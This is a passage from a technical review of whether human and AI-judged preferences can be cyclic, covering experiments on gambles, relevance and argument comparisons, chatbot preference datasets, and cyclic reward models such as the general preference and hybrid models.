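The tests can also miss real cycles. Suppose a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A a third of the time, has the opposite cycle a third of the time, and ranks the options A, B, C a third of the time. A then beats B two thirds of the time, B beats C two thirds of the time, and C beats A one third of the time. These win rates pass both tests, although the person has cyclic preferences two thirds of the time.

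Birnbaum therefore looks at which choices occur together. In the *true-and-error model*, a person has one set of true preferences during a short session and occasionally slips when expressing them. True preferences can change between sessions. The experimenter shows every pair twice per session and estimates the slip rate, which can differ between pairs, from how often the two choices disagree. Repeated comparisons were used earlier in the same way to estimate chance cycles.

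Showing each pair twice helps distinguish true cycles from slips. Suppose people slip 10 percent of the time on every pair. Someone with a transitive ranking will sometimes produce a cycle by chance, but will produce the same one on both showings less than 1 percent of the time, whereas someone with a truly cyclic preference will repeat the cycle 53 percent of the time. The model estimates how often the person holds each of the eight possible patterns, six rankings and two cycles. A statistical test then compares its fit with the fit of a version in which the person never holds either cycle.

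Birnbaum applied this to 24 students, who chose online between gambles with three equally likely prizes, and dropped two whose answers were close to random. In one set of gambles, the prizes depended on the colour of a marble:

| Gamble | Red | White | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | $15 | $15 | $3 |
| Y | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| Z | $27 | $5 | $5 |

X pays more than Y on two colours, Y pays more than Z on two, and Z pays more than X on two. Choosing by the number of wins therefore produces a cycle, as with May's marriage partners. The experiment used four such sets. Each student saw every pair twice in each of 30 short sessions, all within two hours, and so chose from each pair 60 times.

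For 20 of the 22 remaining students, the most common pattern was a ranking. But seven had significant cycles in at least part of the data, and 14 showed evidence of changing their true preferences over time. Birnbaum estimated that cycles made up about 14 percent of all true preference patterns, with 9 percent following the counting rule and 5 percent running in the opposite direction.

Some students were very consistent. One produced the counting cycle on 110 of 120 occasions in two of the sets, and an equally consistent ranking in the other two. Another made mostly transitive choices for 21 sessions, then switched to the counting cycle and repeated it every time in the last eight sessions. That student's win rates over the whole experiment met the triangle condition in all four sets.

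The true-and-error model also has a limitation, since it cannot distinguish the earlier judge, who drew one of three rankings at random for every comparison, from somebody with one cyclic preference and a slip rate of one in three. Birnbaum avoids the problem by assuming that true preferences stay the same within a session. The data give that assumption some support, because students reversed 13.5 percent of their choices within sessions and 18.1 percent between them. Redrawing a ranking for every comparison also cannot explain the student with 110 cycles in 120, because it produces cycles in at most a third of triads.

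The evidence is less secure for students with only occasional cycles. The model fitted poorly for three of the 22, including the one who switched after 21 sessions. Birnbaum also acknowledges that the design may have created some of the behaviour. Every set included a safe gamble and riskier ones, and two students favoured safety so strongly that they always took a guaranteed $8 over a gamble that paid $8, $9 or $10.

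The rate of cycles varied greatly between studies. When Butler and Pogrebna gave the same four sets to a different group in 2018, 44 percent of patterns were cyclic, as estimated by Birnbaum's method. Their participants had to treat the gambles as independent draws, which makes counting wins much harder. Cycles were rare with gambles of Tversky's type. Birnbaum reports that two earlier projects, with 1,405 and 136 participants, found very few people who systematically violated transitivity. One of these was *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* (Birnbaum and Gutierrez, 2007). In a review of further tests, Birnbaum (2010) found few people whose choices matched any version of the threshold rule.

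### Response times and newer statistics

In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2023) tried to separate preferences from noise by timing people's choices. They started from two well-established findings, that people choose an option more consistently and more quickly when it is clearly better. A fast choice therefore suggests a strong preference at that moment.

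Someone who chooses A over B 60 percent of the time may prefer A, or may prefer B but make lopsided errors. The economists count how often each option is chosen within one second, within two seconds and so on. If A is ahead at every cut-off, they conclude that the person prefers A, provided that the errors average out to zero. If the same method shows that the person also prefers B to C and C to A, errors cannot explain the cycle.

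Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied this to two existing experiments with repeated choices between gambles. Response times often did not show which option a person preferred. Among the loops of gambles where they did so for every pair, 19 percent in one experiment and 14 percent in the other were truly cyclic. The researchers found that cycles typically arose when people accepted a series of small trade-offs, such as slightly less money for a slightly better chance, and then made one large trade-off in the opposite direction. They argue that shifting between transitive preferences cannot explain these cycles either. The argument depends on speed measuring strength of preference equally well for both options in a pair, which could fail if, say, one gamble is easier to read.

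Better statistical methods have also restored support for part of Tversky's original finding. Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober repeated his experiment in 2014, with and without time pressure, and compared models by *Bayes factors*, which measure how well one model predicts the data relative to another, averaged over all the probabilities that each model allows. They concluded that almost all of their participants had transitive preferences. In Tversky's data, however, they found strong evidence against weak stochastic transitivity for six of the eight people and against the triangle condition for three, including Participant 1, whose earlier p-value of 0.34 was not significant.

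In *Violations of transitive preference* (2024), Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues then reanalysed Tversky's experiment and four repetitions of it, including those by Regenwetter and colleagues and by Cavagnaro and Davis-Stober. They tested one model in which people weigh the difference in prize against the difference in chance of winning, and another based on a threshold. The data from 41 of 116 people (35 percent) strongly supported a model that violates weak stochastic transitivity, and the data from 27 (23 percent) strongly supported one that violates the triangle condition.

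Those totals combine screened and unscreened studies. Tversky and one later experimenter screened their participants, and data survive only for the people they kept. Among the 77 people in the three unscreened studies, the figures are 31 (40 percent) and 20 (26 percent). Results also differ widely between studies. A model that violates weak stochastic transitivity had strong support for 16 of 30 people in one of them, but only 4 of 18 in the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues.

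The most persuasive result is that, in four of the studies, Ranyard and colleagues could use some of a person's choices to predict whether the rest would violate weak stochastic transitivity. A model with violations had strong support for 20 of the 29 people predicted to show them, compared with five of the 31 others. Random error would not explain why the same people tend to show violations in both sets of choices, but a stable habit of shifting between rankings might. Birnbaum raised this objection to an earlier analysis by the same group, arguing that win rates alone cannot distinguish such a habit from a cyclic preference. Nobody has yet applied the true-and-error model to all five experiments to settle the question.

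### What carries over to chatbot answers

The strongest individual cases make it hard to argue that people never have cyclic preferences under a fixed criterion. The most consistent student Birnbaum tested answered the same question about the same gambles and gave the same cycle nine times in ten. Such cycles don't depend on anything specific to gambles, and the judge in the previous section who counted criteria would also cycle consistently when comparing chatbot answers.

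The rates of cyclic choice in these experiments may not carry over to chatbot comparisons, because answers to an ordinary question aren't selected the way the gambles were. Tversky arranged his gambles so that every improvement in chance came with a smaller prize, and Birnbaum used sets that had already produced many cycles.

Presentation also differs. Gambles consist of two or three numbers or pictures, so people can compare prize with prize and chance with chance. Tversky argued that people are more likely to compare options attribute by attribute when the display separates the attributes, and more likely to form an overall impression of each option when they see the options one after another. Overall impressions work like scores, so choices based on them produce no cycles. Somebody who reads two pages of prose one after the other is closer to the second situation, although a form that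 asks for separate verdicts on accuracy, clarity and tone would encourage comparison by attribute.

However, text may create difficulties that gambles do not. In 2015, Müller-Trede and colleagues induced cycles by describing options with unfamiliar attributes or leaving out information. A later analysis with the true-and-error model found significant cycles in five of 22 people. A reader judging an answer on an unfamiliar subject may be in a similar position.

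The methods are also hard to apply to chatbot responses. Showing each pair in a triad 20 times means showing each response 40 times, and people remember a paragraph far better than a disc with a black sector. They might repeat their earlier choices from memory, which would make a chance cycle look like a stable preference. Birnbaum's design, with two showings per session, is more practical, especially with other questions in between and several days between sessions. Most collections of chatbot comparisons don't include repeated judgements by the same person, so they resemble May's experiment more than the later ones.

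## Human judgements of text on one criterion

The most direct way to look for cyclic preferences over text is to have one person compare every pair among three texts on one named criterion. The closest published study used web pages and found almost no cycles. Nobody seems to have published the same test on chatbot responses, and most datasets of chatbot comparisons lack the necessary comparisons.

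### One person comparing web pages

Carterette, Bennett and colleagues (2008), in *Here or There*, asked whether people find it easier to compare search results in pairs than to grade them one at a time. Six Microsoft employees with experience of judging web pages assessed results for 51 queries from the company's search logs. The results were the top pages from three search engines, with an average of about 12 different pages per query. For some queries, the assessors saw two pages and had to pick the more relevant one. They could not call them equal.

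On average, over 99 percent of triads were transitive, and no assessor fell below 98 percent. The researchers note that Rorvig had already found relevance judgements to be transitive.

These figures imply that both real cycles on a fixed criterion and assessors' slips were rare, even without an estimate of the assessors' error rate. Slips can hide a real cycle as well as create a false one, but slips frequent enough to hide many real cycles would also have created many false ones.

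When one assessor preferred a page, another preferred the alternative about 21 percent of the time, so they did not all share one obvious ranking. Each assessor was consistent but ranked the pages in a somewhat different order, and pooling such judgements can produce a majority cycle.

The criterion was fairly broad. The guidelines told assessors to consider whether a page was on topic, how easily a reader could find the relevant part, whether the site was trustworthy and how well the page matched what the searcher probably wanted. Most of the queries were vague or had several possible meanings. Like the judge who counted criteria, an assessor could have let trustworthiness decide one comparison and ease of finding the relevant part decide the next, but if this happened, it hardly ever produced a cycle.

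The experiment's design may have discouraged cycles, because the page that won a comparison stayed on the screen for the next one and assessors typically took about three seconds per choice. Carterette and colleagues suggest that assessors may have memorised a page, or at least formed an impression of it, instead of rereading it each time. Comparing such impressions is like comparing fixed scores, which cannot produce a cycle. Somebody comparing long chatbot answers, with other questions in between, would have a weaker impression to rely on.

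### Several people judging each pair

Hui and Berberich (2017), in *Transitivity, Time Consumption, and Quality of Preference Judgments in Crowdsourcing*, repeated the exercise with paid workers on a crowdsourcing website. They chose 12 queries with 12 documents each, which gives 66 pairs and 220 triads per query. At least three workers judged each pair, and a majority vote decided the result. One worker rarely judged a whole triad, so any consistency came from agreement between workers.

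The researchers ran the experiment once with forced choices and once with an option to call two documents equivalent. They report that 96 percent of triads were transitive in the first version and 75 percent in the second. It would be easy to read the second figure as a cycle rate of 25 percent, but adding up their results for the 12 queries gives a different picture:

| Version | Triads | Inconsistent triads | Cycles |
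|---|---|---|---|
| Forced choice | 2,640 | 97 | 97 |
| Ties allowed | 2,640 | 668 | 11 |

When workers could declare ties, 530 of the 668 inconsistent triads contained two ties and one clear preference. Workers called A and B equivalent, and B and C equivalent, but preferred one of A and C to the other. As the first section explained, this need not be a mistake. Cycles were far rarer than with forced choices, which would be expected if some workers who were forced to choose had picked at random between documents they found equally good.

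Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, offers another explanation for the gap between 96 percent transitivity in forced choices and 75 percent when ties were allowed. Random choices are transitive 75 percent of the time without ties, but only 48 percent with them (13 of 27 possible outcomes). This accounts for only part of the gap, because forced choices still covered 84 percent of the distance from chance to perfect transitivity, while choices with ties covered 52 percent.

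The selection of documents also kept cycles rare. For each query, Hui and Berberich chose four documents that trained judges had graded highly relevant, four graded relevant and four graded irrelevant. If the crowd workers had always preferred the document with the higher grade, only the 12 triads in which all three documents had the same grade could have been cyclic. Three chatbot responses to the same question are often much closer in quality than documents with different grades.

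Arguments resemble chatbot responses more than web pages do. In *Which argument is more convincing?*, Habernal and Gurevych (2016) collected short arguments on 32 topics from debate websites, where each topic was one side of a debate. Five crowd workers compared each pair of arguments within a topic, chose the more convincing one or called them equal, and wrote down a reason. About 3,900 workers took part, so these judgements are also pooled across people.

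To produce a clean dataset, Habernal and Gurevych removed the cycles. After they discarded ties and the least reliable labels, about 400 pairs per topic remained. They added these pairs to a graph one by one and left out any pair that would have completed a cycle. When they started with the most reliable labels, the first cycle appeared after 199 pairs and they left out 35 pairs per topic. When they started with the least reliable labels, the first cycle appeared after 37 pairs and they left out 60. Many of the cycles therefore probably came from unreliable labels.

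The 35 pairs are about 9 percent of the total, but this percentage does not measure how often cycles occur. One odd choice can complete many cycles, as the dog's choice of apple over meat did, and some of the cycles included more than three arguments.

The cleaned dataset contains 11,650 pairs and no cycles, because Habernal and Gurevych removed them. They conclude that convincingness behaves like a strict ranking once ties are excluded, though they call this a working hypothesis. In *Efficient Pairwise Annotation of Argument Quality* (2020), Gienapp, Stein and colleagues object that the earlier method assumed such a ranking without prior evidence. Their own method assumes a ranking too, because it fits Bradley-Terry scores to the comparisons. Habernal and Gurevych also released the data from before they removed the cycles, so the cyclic triads can still be counted.

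### What chatbot datasets leave out

A preference cycle needs at least three responses, however many people compare them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset for training reward models, drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions and asked for three to five annotators per pair, but it has only two responses per question. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public voting site covered in a later section, also normally compare two responses at a time.

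Studies that name a criterion also often compare only one pair. In *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026), six people compared records of AI agents serving customers, judging each pair on friendliness, clarity or whether the agent solved the problem. The researchers could instruct an agent to perform badly, passably or well, which would have made a natural triad, but they used only two of these levels for each task and criterion.

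In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), human judges compared six chatbot answers to each of 20 questions. To save effort, the researchers arranged the six answers in a ring and paired each one only with its two neighbours. This covers six of the 15 possible pairs, and none of the 20 possible triads has all three of its pairs compared. A judge's choices could form a loop only if the judge preferred the next answer in the same direction around the ring every time. A judge choosing at random would do this for about 3 percent of questions, so a judge with many cyclic triads could easily show no loop.

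A full ranking cannot contain a cycle. For *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026), experts ranked three research reports, and the researchers derived the three pairwise results from that ranking. An expert with cyclic preferences would have had to break the cycle somewhere to rank the reports, and the ranking would not show where.

Ratings have the same effect, because three numbers always have an order. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) showed people two responses at a time and asked them to rate both from 1 to 5. Each response appeared with each of the four others, and its final score was the average of its four ratings. Even if people had rated A above B, B above C, and C above A when they saw each pair, averaging would have produced a ranking or a tie.

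Pairs are also left out to reduce the assessors' work. Fifteen web pages make 105 pairs, and Carterette and colleagues worked out that assessors would need to judge only about 40 if a computer inferred the rest from transitivity and from the pages marked as bad. Amidei suggests annotation software on the same principle. Once an annotator had preferred A to B and B to C, the software would skip the last pair and record A over C, so the data would be transitive even if the annotator would have chosen C over A.

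Studies in which people compared every pair tend not to report whether their judgements of individual texts were cyclic. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a large collection of human preferences between long answers, reports cycle rates only for AI judges. In *An Evaluation Protocol for Generative Conversational Systems*, Lee, Lim and Sedoc (2020) compared ten early chatbots in pairs, but pooled the votes of about a thousand crowd workers over hundreds of prompts.

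Lee and colleagues found a cycle between chatbots in their results. On one set of 200 prompts, workers preferred Blender to DialoGPT and DialoGPT to ConvAI2, but preferred ConvAI2 to Blender by two percentage points. ConvAI2 was otherwise one of the weakest systems. The researchers read through the votes and found 54 for a clearly worse response, all cast by the same seven workers. Those workers' choices correlated negatively with other people's, which suggested that they were guessing and that their votes had apparently been enough to produce the cycle.

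### The criterion in the instructions and the one people use

Even a study with complete triads would have to establish that the judge kept to the criterion. Amidei proposes transitivity as a measure of an annotator's consistency, partly because it doesn't require asking people to judge the same items twice, but warns that it works only if the criterion stays constant. An annotator might appear to have cyclic preferences after preferring sentence 1 to sentence 2 and sentence 2 to sentence 3 for their grammar, then sentence 3 to sentence 1 for its fluency.

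Amidei therefore considers the measure less suitable for very general criteria such as overall quality. The paper presents a method but no human data, and the annotations in its worked example are invented, so it does not show how often annotators switch.

The reasons that Habernal and Gurevych collected suggest that workers had many criteria to switch between, even though all were told to choose the more convincing argument. In one pair about physical education, four of the five workers preferred the same argument, one because it used statistics, two because it discussed health, and one because the other argument was harsh. Elsewhere, workers mentioned logic, morality, or an argument's clear stance.

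People can also believe they are judging one quality while responding to another. Hosking and colleagues had chatbots write some answers assertively and others cautiously, then asked crowd workers to mark factual errors. The researchers also checked a sample carefully themselves. The workers missed some errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. Complex language had a weaker effect. Workers reported factual errors at about the same rate in simple and complex answers, although the researchers found fewer in the complex ones.

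A hidden influence of this kind does not always create cycles. If confidence adds the same bonus to an answer in every comparison, the judge is still choosing by a single score, which combines accuracy and confidence. A cycle can arise only if the influence depends on which two answers are being compared. Suppose answers A, B and C contain zero, one and two factual errors, and that A is hesitant, B neutral and C confident. A reader told to pick the more accurate answer notices a gap of two errors but not a gap of one, and otherwise trusts the more confident answer. This reader prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C.

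This is the same threshold rule, with confidence in place of length. It is plausible because checking facts takes effort and, as Hosking and colleagues point out, annotators look for shortcuts. But their experiment collected ratings and error marks, so it cannot show whether readers produce such cycles.

Another of their findings suggests that judging by the wrong criterion can even make choices more consistent. They included some responses that a chatbot had written for a different question. Workers rightly marked these as irrelevant, but also more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although neither error depends on the question. Hosking and colleagues suspect that workers let their overall opinion of a response affect their judgement of each error. Choices based on an overall opinion would be transitive whichever criterion workers were told to use, even if they applied none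 of them. The 99 percent figure for web pages is therefore good evidence that each assessor had a stable standard, but weaker evidence that the standard was relevance.

Judges may also revise the criterion as they read. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift* in 2024. People need criteria to grade a language model's outputs, but grading leads them to change the criteria. The judge of the blue-sky answers might have rewarded complete explanations at first, then noticed how long the page was and rewarded brevity from then on. The printed instructions would have stayed the same, so the result would look like a cycle under a fixed criterion. Showing the first two pairs again would reveal the change, because the judge would now prefer the shorter answer in both, and all three choices would form a ranking.

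Researchers can also ask for a reason with every choice. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025), annotators said whether they chose a response for being more helpful, more accurate, more concise, less harmful, or something else. With complete triads, this would show whether the choices in a cycle were made for different stated reasons. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven annotators compared 60 pairs of AI-written stories on five criteria, including empathy and narrative complexity, and then gave an overall preference. If an annotator's overall choices formed a cycle, such data could show whether their choices on each criterion did too. Stated reasons are imperfect evidence, however, since the readers swayed by an assertive tone presumably thought they were checking facts.

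### How many cycles error alone would produce

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides a rough baseline for chance cycles in comparisons of chatbot responses. In this study of chatbots that remember personal details, 87 participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. One response in each pair used the participant's stored details and the other did not. Three days later, ten participants repeated 75 of the comparisons without seeing their earlier choices.

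They preferred the same response in 51 of the 75 comparisons, or 68.0 percent. If every disagreement was an independent slip, and all comparisons had the same error rate e, then

2e(1 − e) = 0.32, so e(1 − e) = 0.16 and e = 0.2

By the formula from the first section, a judge with perfectly transitive preferences would then produce cycles in 16 percent of triads. The rate depends on how strongly people felt at the start:

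| First choice | Same response preferred again | Implied error rate | Implied chance cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 (58.6%) | 29% | 21% |
| Much better | 34 of 46 (73.9%) | 15% | 13% |
| All | 51 of 75 (68.0%) | 20% | 16% |

With only 75 comparisons, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 57 to 78 percent, which corresponds to chance cycles in 11 to 22 percent of triads. This range assumes that the comparisons were independent, but they came from only ten people, so the real uncertainty is larger.

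Several of the assumptions probably make the 16 percent estimate too high. Participants could answer that the two responses were about the same, so some of the 24 disagreements may have been changes from a preference to a tie. If half of them were, people reversed 12 of 63 decisive choices, and the estimate falls to just under 10 percent. Assuming the same error rate for every pair also tends to overestimate chance cycles, as the first section showed.

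People may also have changed their minds. Someone who preferred personal answers on Monday and impersonal ones on Thursday would contradict many earlier choices without producing a cycle on either day. In Birnbaum's experiment with gambles, students reversed choices about three quarters as often within a session as between sessions. If the same proportion held here, the estimate would be 12 percent, but this is a guess because Birnbaum's sessions were much less than three days apart.

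Other problems could instead make the error rate look too low. Participants may have remembered some of their earlier choices. The researchers had also selected pairs whose responses differed substantially because of the personal details, and ordinary pairs may be more alike and therefore harder to judge consistently.

Relevance assessors comparing web pages produced cycles in less than 1 percent of triads, whereas the same calculation for chatbot responses gives 10 to 16 percent from error alone under most of these assumptions. The assessors had experience and detailed guidelines, and compared the same pages repeatedly in one sitting, while the chatbot users gave an overall preference and came back days later. We cannot tell from these two studies how much of the difference comes from the texts themselves.

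At an error rate of 20 percent, real cycles would also be hard to detect, because a truly cyclic triad would look cyclic only 52 percent of the time. If 11 percent of triads were truly cyclic and the rest transitive, 20 percent would look cyclic, compared with 16 percent if none were. An experimenter would need about 700 independent triads, or 2,100 comparisons, for an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 percent significance level. This assumes the experimenter already knows the error rate precisely, and measuring it that well would take far more than 75 repeated comparisons.

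## Datasets in which the criterion was switched between comparisons

Most collections of chatbot comparisons leave out too many pairs to show a cycle. Zhang and colleagues built CyclicPreference, a dataset consisting entirely of cycles, to test whether their alternative to the Bradley-Terry model could learn cyclic preferences. They created the cycles by judging different pairs on different criteria.

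### Building a cycle from ratings

They started from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which an AI rated several chatbot responses to each question for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. The construction has four steps:

1. Keep the questions that have at least three responses with ratings on several criteria.
2. Take three responses to one question and check whether the winners form a cycle when different criteria decide different pairs.
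3. Label each pair with the winner on the criterion chosen for that pair.
4. Collect the cyclic triads into a dataset.

Zhang and colleagues made four versions of the dataset, each leaving out one of the four criteria and containing between 216 and 363 instances. They kept only the triads that formed a cycle, so these counts don't measure how common cycles are.

Suppose three responses have these ratings:

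| Response | Honesty | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 3 |

A beats B by 4 to 3 on honesty, B beats C by 5 to 3 on helpfulness, and C beats A by 5 to 4 on honesty, so the labels form a cycle. A model trained on these labels receives the question, the responses and the winners, but no information showing that the criterion changed.

If we write the criterion next to each label, the cycle disappears. The order is C, A, B on honesty and B, A, C on helpfulness. Two reward models, one for each criterion, could reproduce all three labels. The cycle is therefore only apparent, unlike the one produced by the judge who counted criteria and applied that same rule to every pair.

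An AI gave each response one rating per criterion, and the researchers derived the choices from these ratings rather than having a judge make them. Ratings on a single criterion cannot form a cycle. Zhang and colleagues describe the labels as "human-provided preferences", but the labels were derived from the AI's ratings.

### When the recipe works

Two criteria can produce a cycle if they rank two responses in opposite orders and a third response lies between those two on one of the criteria. In the example, honesty and helpfulness rank B and C in opposite orders, and A lies between them on honesty. Comparing A with B and C on honesty, and B with C on helpfulness, therefore produces a cycle. A's helpfulness rating isn't used, so it could be anything from 1 to 5.

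No other arrangement of two criteria produces a cycle. One criterion must decide at least two of the three pairs, and if it decides all three, the result is a ranking. If it decides two, those pairs share a response. In a cycle, that response wins one comparison and loses the other, so it lies between the other two responses on that criterion. The second criterion must then reverse the order of those other two.

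Cycles become easier to make as the number of criteria grows. If there are no tied ratings, a person who picks the criterion for each pair can make a cycle from any three responses, unless all the criteria agree on the best response or all agree on the worst. If the criteria ranked responses independently and at random, this would be possible for 50 percent of triads with two criteria, 81 percent with three and 93 percent with four. A judge who always preferred the response that won on at least two of three such criteria would produce a cycle in only one triad in 18. Real ratings tend to agree more and often tie, so the real percentages are lower, but finding a few hundred cycles in a large set of ratings is not surprising.

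### Two examples with supposedly constant criteria

Zhang and colleagues also give two examples from UltraFeedback to show that cycles can occur "even without changing the criteria". The first is a question about the history and significance of the Mississippi Arts Center in Jackson. Response A confuses the centre with other institutions, B gets its founding year and location wrong, and C describes an art museum instead.

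| Response | Instruction following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 14 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 13 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 17 |

According to their analysis, A beats B because A is more accurate, some evaluators prefer B to C because B discusses the right institution, and others prefer C to A because C is thorough and helpful. The reason changes with each comparison, and the evaluator seems to change too, since the analysis refers to "some" evaluators and "others". The evaluators are also hypothetical, because UltraFeedback contains ratings, not choices between pairs.

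The ratings clearly favor C, which has the highest total and wins on more criteria than it loses against each of the other responses. B beats C only on truthfulness. The claim that A is more accurate than B is also hard to reconcile with the truthfulness ratings, which are 3 for A and 5 for B.

The second example, about a school cooking competition, has the same problem. A has to beat B to complete the cycle, but B has higher ratings on everything except instruction following. Zhang and colleagues say only that some evaluators "might prefer" A for its structure and detail.

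### Why one model gets every pair right and the other cannot

The *general preference model*, which Zhang and colleagues propose, describes each response by a list of numbers instead of a single score. In the simplest version, the list has two numbers, which we can picture as an arrow of fixed length. If θ is the direction of a response's arrow, then

P(A beats B) = σ(sin(θ(A) − θ(B)) / 0.1)

where 0.1 is a setting that makes the predictions more decisive. A is the likely winner if its arrow is less than half a turn ahead of B's. Arrows at 240, 120 and 0 degrees for A, B and C therefore form a cycle, because each is a third of a turn ahead of the next, and C is a third of a turn ahead of A. Each wins with a probability above 99.9 percent. Arrows at 100, 50 and 0 degrees all fit within half a turn and give the ranking A, B, C.

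Zhang and colleagues prove that the underlying formula can reproduce any win rates between 0 and 1 among a finite set of responses, if each response is represented by enough numbers. The Bradley-Terry model is a special case in which each response has two numbers, its score and a number that is the same for every response.

Both kinds of model started from Gemma-2B-it, a small Google language model, and were trained on each version of CyclicPreference for 50 passes through the data. The test pairs came from the same dataset.

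| Criterion left out | Bradley-Terry | General preference model |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | 62.4% | 100% |
| Honesty | 61.6% | 100% |
| Truthfulness | 50.0% | 100% |
| Helpfulness | 62.9% | 100% |

No scores fit a cycle, so a single score per response can get at most two of its three pairs right, which limits accuracy over complete triads to 66.7 percent. Three of the six possible orders get two pairs right and the other three get one, so an order picked at random averages 50 percent.

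Zhang and colleagues write that a Bradley-Terry model "behaves like a random guess" on cycles. The phrase describes the even split the model should predict, which they illustrate with rock, paper and scissors in a conference presentation. In practice, training leaves small differences between the scores, and these determine which response the model picks. Three of the four results in the table are closer to the two-thirds ceiling than to 50 percent.

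The experiment shows that the general preference model can represent cycles and learn them from a small dataset. It is not evidence that people have cyclic preferences, because the researchers created the cycles and the model can represent almost any pattern of winners. Even so, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* credits Zhang and colleagues with highlighting "the prevalence of intransitive preferences" in language model alignment.

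### Whether allowing cycles improves predictions

Another, indirect argument is that ordinary preferences may contain cycles if models that allow cycles predict those preferences better than Bradley-Terry models do. Zhang and colleagues trained both kinds of model on about 80,000 comparisons and tested them on RewardBench, where a model has to identify the better of two responses to a question. The general preference model, which allows cycles, raised the average score over the Bradley-Terry model from 74.85 to 82.29 percent with Gemma-2B-it, and from 90.56 to 91.90 percent with the larger Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

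The ability to represent cycles cannot in itself improve a model's results on RewardBench, because each test item has one better and one worse response. A suitable set of scores could get every item right. Cycles in the training data might have made the Bradley-Terry model less accurate, but we can't tell from an improvement on RewardBench whether there were any.

The size of the improvement also depends on how well the researchers trained the Bradley-Terry model. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* trained both from scratch and added a third, the *Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model*, which combines an ordinary score with the arrows:

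preference for A over B = r(A) − r(B) + cyclic term

| Starting model and study | Bradley-Terry | General preference | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-it, Zhang and colleagues | 74.85 | 82.29 | – |
| Gemma-2B-it, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 79.76 | 80.99 | 82.20 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Zhang and colleagues | 90.56 | 91.90 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* | 90.46 | 91.14 | 91.99 |

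With Gemma-2B-it, the general preference model's lead over Bradley-Terry fell from 7.4 points to 1.2, mostly because the Bradley-Terry model did better. With the larger model, the lead fell from 1.3 points to 0.7.

Zhang and colleagues also tried 16 variants of their model with each starting model, changing the number of dimensions and some technical details. The scores of 82.29 and 91.90 are the highest from each set of 16. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the variants averaged 91.0, and three scored below the Bradley-Terry model. The four variants with the complete design all beat the Bradley-Terry model, by 0.8 to 1.3 points, so a small advantage probably remains even without picking the best variant.

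Arrows alone cannot represent three responses that form a cycle and a fourth that beats them all. The fourth arrow would have to be less than half a turn ahead of each of the others, which is impossible because the arrows in a cycle are spread around the whole circle. Two numbers per response are not enough for this case, although four are. The hybrid model can represent it by giving the fourth response a high ordinary score.

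*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* tested this on more UltraFeedback data, again using a different criterion for each pair in a cycle. Accuracy first rose from about 50 to 75 percent as the models learned to recognise the best response, then towards 100 percent as they learned the cycle. The hybrid model learned the first part faster and ended up more accurate than a general preference model with four numbers per response. Like CyclicPreference, this test measures what the models can represent.

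On RewardBench 2, a harder test in which most items require picking the best of four responses, the hybrid model beat the better of the other two by 1.2 points with Gemma-2B-it and 0.9 points with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. With Llama, the general preference model had no advantage over Bradley-Terry, scoring 70.08 percent against 70.10. One score per response is enough for this test too, since a model only needs to rank the correct response first.

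*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* emphasizes questions with several equally good answers, where the hybrid model also came first. But a model that gives each response a single score can handle these questions by scoring all the good answers similarly. The hybrid model's lead was also tiny. Every result in this category is a multiple of 1/102, which suggests that there were 102 questions and that the hybrid model got one more right than its closest rival.

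Extra features in the newer models could also explain their gains. The general preference model and the hybrid model can both adjust the weight of each dimension to the question and fix the length of their vectors. When *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* removed such features from the hybrid model one at a time, the change in its average score on RewardBench 2 ranged from a 1.1-point fall to a 0.6-point rise. These changes are about as large as the hybrid model's lead, and every version could still represent cycles. A more informative comparison would give a model the same extra capacity but make it produce a single score.

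*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* acknowledges that the cyclic term may also capture some transitive preferences, which an ordinary score could represent. If the term were purely cyclic, its arrows would average to zero. In one trained hybrid model, where each arrow had length 1, the average was (0.13, −0.51), which has a length of about 0.53. For comparison, arrows spread evenly over half a circle, which cannot form a cycle, would have an average of length 0.64.

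### Training chatbots with these models

Better predictions should also make a preference model more useful for training chatbots. Zhang and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares a chatbot's responses with those of GPT-4-turbo. Chatbots trained with the general preference model had higher win rates than those trained with Bradley-Terry scores in all 12 comparisons, but they wrote longer responses. In the most extreme case, their responses had an average length of 3,249, against 1,969 for the Bradley-Terry version. After a correction for length, the Bradley-Terry versions were ahead in 10 of the 12 comparisons.

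Zhang and colleagues suggest that their model may better recognise the value of comprehensive answers, which would make the correction partly unfair. But it may just have learned to favour longer answers. When they changed the training method to account for length, the two versions scored almost the same on the corrected measure, at 45.55 and 45.51 percent.

Chatbots trained with the hybrid model did better after the length correction, but the most successful training method gave its cyclic term less than its normal weight. Over three rounds of training, the ordinary score had 2, 1.71 and 1.58 times its normal weight, while the cyclic term had 0, 0.29 and 0.42 times. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the preference model, this gave a corrected win rate of 41.90 percent, compared with 40.62 percent when both parts kept their normal weights throughout and 38.66 percent when the cyclic term had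 the higher weights and the score the lower ones.

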